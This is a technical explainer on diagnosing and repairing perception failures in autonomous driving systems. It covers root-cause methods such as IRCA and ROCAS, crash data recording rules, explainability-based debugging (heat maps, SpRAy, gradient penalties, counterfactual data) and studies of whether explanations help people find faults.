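Autoware's perception system can have ten modules, arranged in branches that merge, so testing them by hand is slow. Wang and colleagues developed interventional root cause analysis (IRCA) to automate the tests. IRCA first compares each module's output with the truth to find missing, nonexistent, mislabeled or misplaced objects. Where branches merge, it corrects one branch's output and checks the merged result, which often rules out a whole branch. It then repeatedly halves the remaining chain until it finds the faulty modules.

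In one case, a cyclist next to a car disappeared from the object list. A neural network in one branch had failed to recognize the cyclist, and a clustering program in another had merged the cyclist and the car into one object. The cyclist disappeared only because both branches failed, so fixing either one could solve the problem.

In a test on Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, it took two corrections to make the system detect a pedestrian it had missed. Correcting the camera detector wasn't enough, because the module that combined the sensor data didn't use the detector's result.

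Wang and colleagues compared IRCA with three earlier methods on faults that Autoware's developers had reported and on faults that Wang's team had inserted. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

| Method | Reported faults | One inserted fault | Several inserted faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRCA | 95.4 | 96.7 | 88.6 |
| AID | 75.0 | 94.2 | 63.6 |
| DVCA | 67.2 | 91.2 | 57.3 |
| RCD | 47.2 | 87.1 | 59.6 |

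All four methods did well when there was only one fault. IRCA's advantage was much larger when there were several, because AID and DVCA tended to miss some of them. For the reported faults, IRCA needed about three replacements and less than five minutes on average.

In the first column, a method gets full credit for finding any one complete set of faults that explains the failure. IRCA's score for the camera-lidar system fell from 97.5% to 78.3% when the researchers counted the faults in every branch. The lower score matters more to a developer who wants to repair every branch so that each can compensate if the others fail.

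IRCA also worked on a real car. The car missed a pedestrian standing about 13 meters ahead, close to a parked car, and correcting the clustering module's output let it detect the pedestrian. But the method requires the correct output. A simulator can supply this, but in the road test a person at the scene had to observe what was there. IRCA also assumes that each fault along a path is enough to cause the failure alone, so it isn't designed for faults that cause a failure only in combination.

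### Searching for the wrong setting

Sometimes the faulty element is a single number. Apollo has 1,114 adjustable settings, such as how much distance to keep from an obstacle. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *ROCAS*, search for the setting behind a crash in four steps:

1. Replay the crash in a simulator.
2. Make small changes to the scene until the crash disappears, which identifies the object that triggered it.
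3. Compare the messages between modules in the two runs to find the module that diverged first.
4. Restore the original scene and change that module's settings until the crash disappears again.

In one example, a car driven by a research system called LAV stopped suddenly in a roundabout, where another vehicle could have hit it from behind. When the researchers removed a red truck from the scene, the car drove on. A neural network had mistaken the truck for something like a red light and given a braking probability of around 0.2, which was above the car's braking threshold of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but changing the maximum speed didn't.

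The researchers tested ROCAS on 144 simulated accidents of 12 types. It found a responsible setting for ten of the types. In the other two, the car lacked an ability that no setting could supply, such as avoiding a vehicle approaching from the side or rear. Comparing the messages reduced the number of settings to search by 85.8% on average. Without that step, the search found nothing within 12 hours.

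However, changing a setting can prevent a crash without being a good repair. In another type of accident, LAV responded to the wrong traffic light, and ROCAS prevented the stop by raising the braking setting from 0.1 to 0.9. With that setting, the car would ignore a real red light unless the network's confidence that it should brake was above 90%. Feng and colleagues tested the changed settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original scenes and found that the cars completed more of their missions. But scenes so close to the originals may not show what happens at an ordinary red light. The researchers say that ROCAS can help adjust a setting but doesn't fix the underlying problem, and that a person still has to work out why the setting mattered.

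*ACAV* (2024) analyzes recordings of accidents to find the events that caused them. It found them in 103 of 110 recordings from Apollo. Wang and colleagues argue that this approach struggles when many modules depend on one another, though they were promoting a competing method.

Fang, Tang and Liu (2025), in *Counterfactual-Based Root Cause Analysis for Misconfigurations in Autonomous Driving Systems*, note that most tests of settings show only that something is wrong, and use counterfactuals to identify which setting is responsible. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis* (2025) covers software errors as well as physical faults in perception, such as a sensor that has lost its calibration. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, start from the fault rather than the failure. They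 insert sensor faults into Apollo and look for the ones that lead to dangerous driving, which can give engineers a list of possible causes before any crash happens.

### What the car has to record

Engineers can replay a crash only if the car recorded enough data. ROCAS needs the positions of the car and nearby road users, and the messages between modules. For the last 30 seconds before a crash, this data takes up only about 30 megabytes. The simulator then creates new camera images and lidar points, which may not reproduce an error that depended on the street lighting or a pedestrian's coat. To investigate such an error, engineers need the original sensor data, which takes up far more space.

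The law requires much less than this. Event data recorders, which most new cars have, store basic readings such as speed and braking. US rules originally required five seconds of these readings before a crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA extended the period to 20 seconds for future cars. A five-second record would have missed the Tempe car's first detection of the woman, and even 20 seconds of speed and braking wouldn't show how the software had labeled her.

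UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver steering. It requires a separate data storage system for automated driving, which records when the driving software switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency maneuver. These records can help settle whether the person or the software was driving. They don't include the object list or predicted paths that an engineer would need for a replay.

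In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the more serious ones. A report describes the circumstances and outcome of a crash but does not reproduce the software's logs. It can also omit important facts. Cruise's first reports, for example, left out that the car had dragged a woman. To find the cause of a crash, a company therefore needs to record much more than the order requires it to report.

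### Networks with no parts to replace

These methods may only partly work on an end-to-end network, which has no separate parts. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that ROCAS could still find the object that triggered a crash in such a system, but not the module or setting responsible.

Modular systems have a similar problem on a smaller scale. In the roundabout case, ROCAS identified the setting that made the car brake, but it couldn't explain why the network responded to a red truck by braking.

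Some end-to-end networks also produce readable outputs, but replacing these with correct ones helps locate a failure only if the planned trajectory depends on them. In Zeng and colleagues' planner, for example, correcting the boxes around other vehicles would not change the trajectory.

Engineers can instead replace information inside the network, as Jeon and colleagues did with another vehicle's predicted position. This is less precise than replacing a module's output, because the same activations may also carry other information, so changing them could prevent a crash for an unrelated reason.

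Engineers can also replay the crash with earlier and later versions of the whole network. If an earlier version avoids the crash, they can look at what changed in the training data between the two. But retraining can change millions of numbers at once, so this comparison, like Uber's rerun, can't show which change made the difference.

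## How developers use explanations to fix a system

Once engineers know which part of a car failed, they still have to decide what to change. An explanation gives them a guess about the cause, and a repair based on a wrong guess can leave the fault in place or add a new one. A careful repair takes six steps:

1. State the explanation as a hypothesis that a test could refute.
2. Search the fleet's logs for similar cases.
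3. Change the training data, a rule or the design.
4. Rerun recorded scenes with the changed software.
5. Look for new errors.
6. Check the result on the road.

The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates these steps. A test car's detector gives each object a score for "pedestrian" and a score for "cyclist", and reports the object if either score is above 0.40. One evening it fails to report a man pushing a bicycle across the road, and the operator has to brake. His scores were 0.30 for "pedestrian" and 0.25 for "cyclist".

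### Testing the first guess

A heat map shows negative shares on the bicycle, so the engineers suspect that it lowers the pedestrian score. They paint it out of the recording, and the score rises to 0.50. This fits their guess, but the score could also have risen because the bicycle's frame no longer hides the man's legs. To test this, they replace the bicycle with a shopping cart that hides the same part of his legs. The score is now 0.47, so the hidden legs explain little of the drop.

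The two guesses would have led to different repairs. If hidden legs were the problem, the detector would need more images of people behind carts, hedges and parked cars. Since the bicycle is the problem, the engineers look at how often bicycles appear in the training data, which contains 9,800 cyclists and 50,000 pedestrians, only 200 of whom are pushing bicycles. When a person and a bicycle appear together, "cyclist" is the correct label 98% of the time, so the detector could reduce its training error by treating a bicycle as evidence against "pedestrian".

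Researchers call this a spurious correlation, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. The bicycle is only partly a false cue because the detector must use it to recognize cyclists, which rules out some of the repairs below.

### Finding similar failures

One missed man could be bad luck. The engineers need to know how often the detector misses people pushing bicycles, but a missed person has no entry in the log. They can search instead for traces that such a person might leave:

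- an object labeled "cyclist" that moves at walking speed;
- a moving cluster of lidar points with no matching object from the camera;
- a person whom the detector found only at close range, and whom the software can trace back to earlier images.

Suppose the search finds 600 people pushing bicycles, and the detector missed 240 of them (40%), compared with 6% of other pedestrians at similar distances. The true miss rate may be higher than 40%, because the search can't find people who left no trace.

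Ordinary testing would hardly reveal this. If 0.4% of the pedestrians in a test set push bicycles, missing 40% of them instead of 6% raises the overall miss rate only from 6.0% to about 6.1%. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that test data often contains the same false correlations as the training data, so a high average score can overstate how well a model will work elsewhere.

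In this case the engineers already knew which group to look for. When engineers don't know this, they can train a separate model to predict the detector's errors from recorded properties of each scene, as Cao and colleagues did for camera and lidar detectors. The model can find patterns only in those properties, so it can't directly link errors to bicycles if nobody has recorded which pedestrians have one.

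Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, avoid the need for such records by grouping heat maps. Their method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

1. Compute a heat map for each image. The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed to it.
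2. Measure how similar the heat maps are to one another.
3. Use spectral clustering, which finds groups of items with strong links between them, to sort the maps.
4. Have a person look at each group and work out what its maps have in common.

For two heat maps *h* and *h*′, a common measure of similarity is

similarity = exp(−‖*h* − *h*′‖²/2*σ*²)

where *σ* sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. If the squared distance is 2*σ*², the similarity is 0.37. If it is 8*σ*², the similarity is only 0.02, so the two maps will probably end up in different groups unless other maps link them.

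Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The classifier recognized horses in four ways. Two relied on a source tag, a line of text that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Experiments confirmed this reading of the heat maps. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classifier's "horse" decision, and adding it to a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse".

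SpRAy also revealed that a second model, a neural network, partly recognized airplanes by the uniform blue padding at the edges of their images, which was there only because the network needed square images. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 of the model's classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended SpRAy to larger datasets by drawing the groups as a two-dimensional map that people can inspect.

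Rare failures remain hard to find. Delzer and Bender found that SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and with very small groups. In the training data of the invented case, only one pedestrian in 250 is pushing a bicycle, so SpRAy could easily put the heat maps for these pedestrians in a larger group.

### Penalizing the wrong evidence

A developer who knows which evidence a network should ignore can include this in its training. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the usual measure of error. Training minimizes

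loss = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + *λ*₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + *λ*₂ Σⱼ *θ*ⱼ²

The first term is the ordinary error. For image *n* and class *k*, *y*ₙₖ is 1 if the class is correct and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class. The last term discourages large values of the network's parameters *θ*.

The middle term is the new one. A person marks each pixel *i* of image *n* that should be irrelevant by setting *A*ₙᵢ to 1, and sets it to 0 for the other pixels. The derivative is a gradient, as in the simplest heat maps. If the gradient is 0.3 at a marked pixel, the penalty is 0.09*λ*₁, and halving the gradient cuts the penalty to a quarter. Unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty.

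Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equal. If *λ*₁ is much higher, the network does not learn from the correct answers and does no better than guessing. The usual method, trying several values and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy, can fail here because the validation data may contain the same false cue.

The researchers tested the penalty on pictures of handwritten digits, each with a small gray square in one corner. In the training data the square's shade revealed the digit, but in the test data it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in the test. A network trained and tested on digits without squares reached 96%. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%.

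Developers may not have to mark every image, which would take a lot of work. In a set of simple colored pictures, marking 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough to make the network switch to another rule, as long as every training step included some of the marked ones.

This penalty is a poor way to fix the detector's failure to see the man. If the engineers marked bicycles as irrelevant, the penalty would discourage the detector from using bicycles to recognize cyclists. It also uses gradients, so it covers only tiny changes in the image, not the removal of a whole bicycle. The method is better suited to details that never matter, such as a smudge on the lens of one test car.

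Class Artifact Compensation, a family of methods that Delzer and Bender review, has a similar problem. One version finds the direction *v* in the network's activations that represents the false cue, and replaces each image's value along that direction with the average for images without the cue:

*x*′ = (*I* − *vv*ᵀ)*x* + *vv*ᵀ*z*

Here *x* is the list of activations, *v* has length 1, multiplying by *I* leaves a list unchanged, and *z* is the average list for images without the cue. For example, if *v* is (1, 0), *x* is (5, 2) and *z* is (1, 3), the result is (1, 2). This changes nothing except the cue, but it removes the cue for every class. Delzer and Bender warn that a false cue for one class can be valid evidence for another, as a bicycle is for the class "cyclist".

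### Changing the data, a rule or the design

The simplest repair is to add images of people pushing bicycles to the training data. The engineers use 400 of the 600 cases for training and keep 200 for testing. They put all images of the same person in the same set, since otherwise the detector could pass the test by recognizing someone from the training data.

They can also give the rare group more weight. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, whereas a method called Group DRO minimizes the error of the worst group. Suppose people pushing bicycles make up 1% of the data, and the engineers compare two versions of the detector:

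| Version | Error, most people | Error, people pushing bicycles | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.153 |

Ordinary training selects A because its average error is lower. Group DRO selects B because its error on its worst group is 0.40, compared with 0.90 for A. Whether B is better for a car depends on how dangerous each kind of error is, which neither method takes into account.

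Engineers can also train the detector on counterfactual images. The image in which the engineers painted out the bicycle shows the same man, so its correct label is still "pedestrian". Training on both versions teaches the detector to label a walking man as a pedestrian with or without a bicycle. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) automates this by generating counterfactual explanations and adding them to the training data.

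Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other repair methods on image classifiers, using little data with very strong false correlations. The methods that used explanations generally did better than those that didn't, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender helped develop CFKD, so an independent comparison would be useful. The tests did not involve driving. Delzer and Bender also cite earlier comparisons in which ordinary training sometimes matched or beat specialized repair methods.

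Most of the methods also needed someone to label the groups. Validation sets contained too few examples of the rare groups for the researchers to reliably choose the best settings or version of a model. A company with a large fleet can reduce this problem by searching its logs for more cases, which makes the search as important as the choice of method.

In one example from vehicles, reported by Kuznietsov and colleagues, Nowak and colleagues used heat maps to find false detections by a network that locates bus chargers. They then used the maps to create more training data, which made the network more robust.

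The engineers could also leave the detector alone and change how the car uses its scores. If "pedestrian" and "cyclist" are mutually exclusive, the probability that the object is one or the other is 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55, above the threshold of 0.40. The detector split this probability between two labels, so neither score reached the threshold. Reporting a "person" whenever the sum exceeds 0.40 would have detected the man without retraining. It would also produce more false alarms, and the prediction software would need a way to handle a person of unknown type. In Tempe, Uber's software had no good way to predict the path of an object with an uncertain label.

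### Rerunning old scenes and checking the road

Suppose the engineers retrain the detector with the new cases and run both versions on recorded scenes. The results are:

| Group | Number | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pushing bicycles, missed | 200 | 80 | 18 |
| Other pedestrians, missed | 5,000 | 300 | 305 |
| Cyclists, missed | 2,000 | 100 | 160 |
| Parked bicycles reported as people | 1,000 | 10 | 45 |

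The repair cut misses from 40% to 9% in the group it was meant to help. But the detector now misses 8% of cyclists, up from 5%, and the total number of missed people has risen from 480 to 483. It also misclassifies more parked bicycles as people, which could cause needless braking. An engineer who reran only the original scene would not have seen these new errors. The next version's training data probably also needs more cyclists and parked bicycles.

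The engineers can use recorded scenes alone to test whether the detector finds the man, but they need a simulator to learn whether the car would stop for him.

Developers can then run the new detector on the road without letting it control the car and compare its output with the old detector's. If the new detector finds all of the next 300 people pushing bicycles, developers can be about 95% confident that its miss rate for such people is below 1%. This assumes that the encounters are independent and that someone would notice a miss. If a car meets such a person every 500 miles, the check takes 150,000 miles of driving.

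Driving companies' accounts from 2025 and 2026 cover parts of this process. Waymo says its engineers discovered the school bus fault while investigating an increase in its cars passing buses, so they started from a pattern across the fleet rather than an explanation of one output. They traced the fault to a software release and installed a fix within weeks, but violations continued. Waymo also says an earlier update made its cars significantly less likely to hit gates and chains. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars encountered these barriers before and after the update to check this. Avride says it restricted lane changes and added a collision warning for its operators, which makes the failure less dangerous even if its cause remains.

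### Monitors that run in the car

While engineers work on a repair, a monitor can protect people and find new cases for the engineers to study. Kuznietsov and colleagues describe several monitors for perception. One, by Hacker and colleagues, checks a network that recognizes traffic signs. It hides parts of the image to make a heat map, then measures the distance between this map and a stored map for the same kind of sign. A large distance suggests that the network recognized the sign for an unusual reason. Another, by Keser and colleagues, uses a second network to identify concepts people can understand, then checks whether those concepts make the detector's output plausible.

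To catch cases like the man the detector missed, a monitor could slow the car whenever lidar tracks a human-sized object moving toward the lane and the detector finds nothing there. If the monitor checks ten times a second and 0.1% of checks produce a false alarm, it will raise 36 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row would remove many of these but delay the response by 0.2 seconds, in which a car traveling at 12 m/s covers 2.4 meters. It also wouldn't remove false alarms from something like a moving bush, which could trigger every check.

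Kuznietsov and colleagues reviewed 84 publications and identified five uses of explainable AI for safe and trustworthy driving, including monitoring. The table shows how all five apply to the case of the missed man.

| Use | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable design | The system's own design shows how inputs lead to outputs | Separate scores for "person", "bicycle" and "riding" |
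| Interpretable surrogate models | A readable model approximates an opaque one | A model that predicts misses from distance, lighting and bicycles |
| Interpretable monitoring | A readable model checks outputs as the car drives | The lidar check |
| Auxiliary explanations | The system produces extra information about its output | A heat map of the man |
| Interpretable safety validation | A readable algorithm creates difficult behavior by other road users for tests | Simulated people who stop or turn back while pushing bicycles |

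Training penalties and counterfactual data don't fit into one row, because they use an explanation to change the model. They usually start from an auxiliary explanation or a surrogate model. Kuznietsov and colleagues caution that auxiliary explanations usually don't reveal enough to improve safety, and that surrogate models can't guarantee it. They found only five publications on safety validation, and none of the monitoring methods came with a user study, which raises the question of whether people who are given explanations actually find faults.

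### Whether people find the fault

The best-known evidence that explanations help developers fix a system comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled each animal by whether the photograph had snow or a light background, regardless of what the animal looked like.

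The researchers showed ten predictions from a classifier that labels pictures as huskies or wolves to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME's explanations for the same pictures, and answered the questions again.

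| Response | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the conditions were favorable. The classifier relied on one obvious false cue, snow, and its two mistakes made that cue easy to guess, so almost half of the students had suspected it before they saw any explanation. The study also had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations.

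In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested more kinds of fault. In one test, they put every bird in the training data in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds and could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures with no animal. Heat maps correctly highlighted the backgrounds, but they were little help with wrong labels in the training data. The map for a mislabeled picture looked much the same whether the network had learned from the wrong label or the right one.

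The researchers then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling a model that identifies dog breeds. The testers saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and said whether they would recommend the model for sale on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings for three kinds of heat map.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
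|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Most testers noticed that the maps for the second model did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Testers rejected the third model more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues note that testers may have relied on the predictions because people can judge dog breeds for themselves.

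A developer often doesn't know what false cue to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied this situation with models that relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. A model counted as relying on a cue if adding the cue changed the model's answer to the class associated with it more than 85% of the time.

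They ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Some participants learned in advance which false cues might be present, and others did not. They saw SmoothGrad heat maps, influential training examples, results from a method called TCAV, or only the model's predictions. TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as "striped pattern", affects a class score, but someone has to choose the concept first. The participants rated whether they would recommend each model, again from 1 to 5. These are the median ratings for models that relied on a false cue:

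| Explanation | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no participants clearly rejected the bad models without being told what to look for, and that only the TCAV group did when told. The explanations had some effect, because even participants who hadn't been told gave lower ratings than those who saw no explanation, a difference the paper reports as statistically significant. But a rating of 3 shows doubt about the model without identifying its fault.

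Heat maps also tended to highlight the tag even when the model didn't rely on it, so a highlighted bicycle would not prove that the bicycle affected the detector. The methods did worst with the blurred background, which has no clear shape for a person to notice.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown false cues, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds do so. Even when an explanation contains evidence of a false cue, a person may not act on it, as the testers who recommended the background model showed. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) says that the real usefulness of explanations for debugging is still hard to measure, and calls for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models.

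An engineer investigating a missed pedestrian has an advantage over these participants, because the failure suggests what to look for. To confirm a suspicion about a visible cue, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing images that contain the cue and making heat maps for the class associated with it. In the invented case, this means using images of people with bicycles and making heat maps for the "cyclist" score as well as the "pedestrian" score. For faults that nobody suspects, grouping thousands of heat maps seems more promising than looking at them one at a time, since SpRAy found the airplane padding by grouping them.

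### Studies of practitioners

Other studies also give reasons for caution about what people learn from explanations. Alqaraawi and colleagues, cited in the 2020 debugging study, found that LRP heat maps helped people understand an image classifier but were only of limited help in predicting its output for new images. In a large study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, Nguyen and colleagues found heat maps no more effective than showing people similar training images. Developers do need some help, since research by Patel and colleagues, cited by Ribeiro and colleagues, found that practitioners consistently overestimated their models' accuracy. A driving company could start with the simpler method and show an engineer the training images most similar to the missed man. If nearly all of them showed cyclists, this would suggest the same hypothesis as the heat map.

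These studies mostly measured whether people could judge a model or predict its behavior, but Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether people could improve one. Their text classifier distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on its own test data but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on names and other details that didn't carry over. When the researchers removed many of these details, accuracy fell to 88.6% on the original test but rose to 69.0% on the web pages.

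The researchers then showed the worse classifier's explanations to online workers with no expertise in machine learning, who marked words the classifier should ignore. After each round, the researchers retrained it without those words. Three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed around 200 words, and accuracy on the web pages improved even though the workers had never seen them.

This is good evidence that explanations can lead to a repair, but words are much easier to work with than pixels. A worker can see that an author's name shouldn't decide whether a message is about religion, and deleting the name from every message does little harm. An engineer can't delete bicycles from a detector's training data, because the car still has to recognize cyclists.
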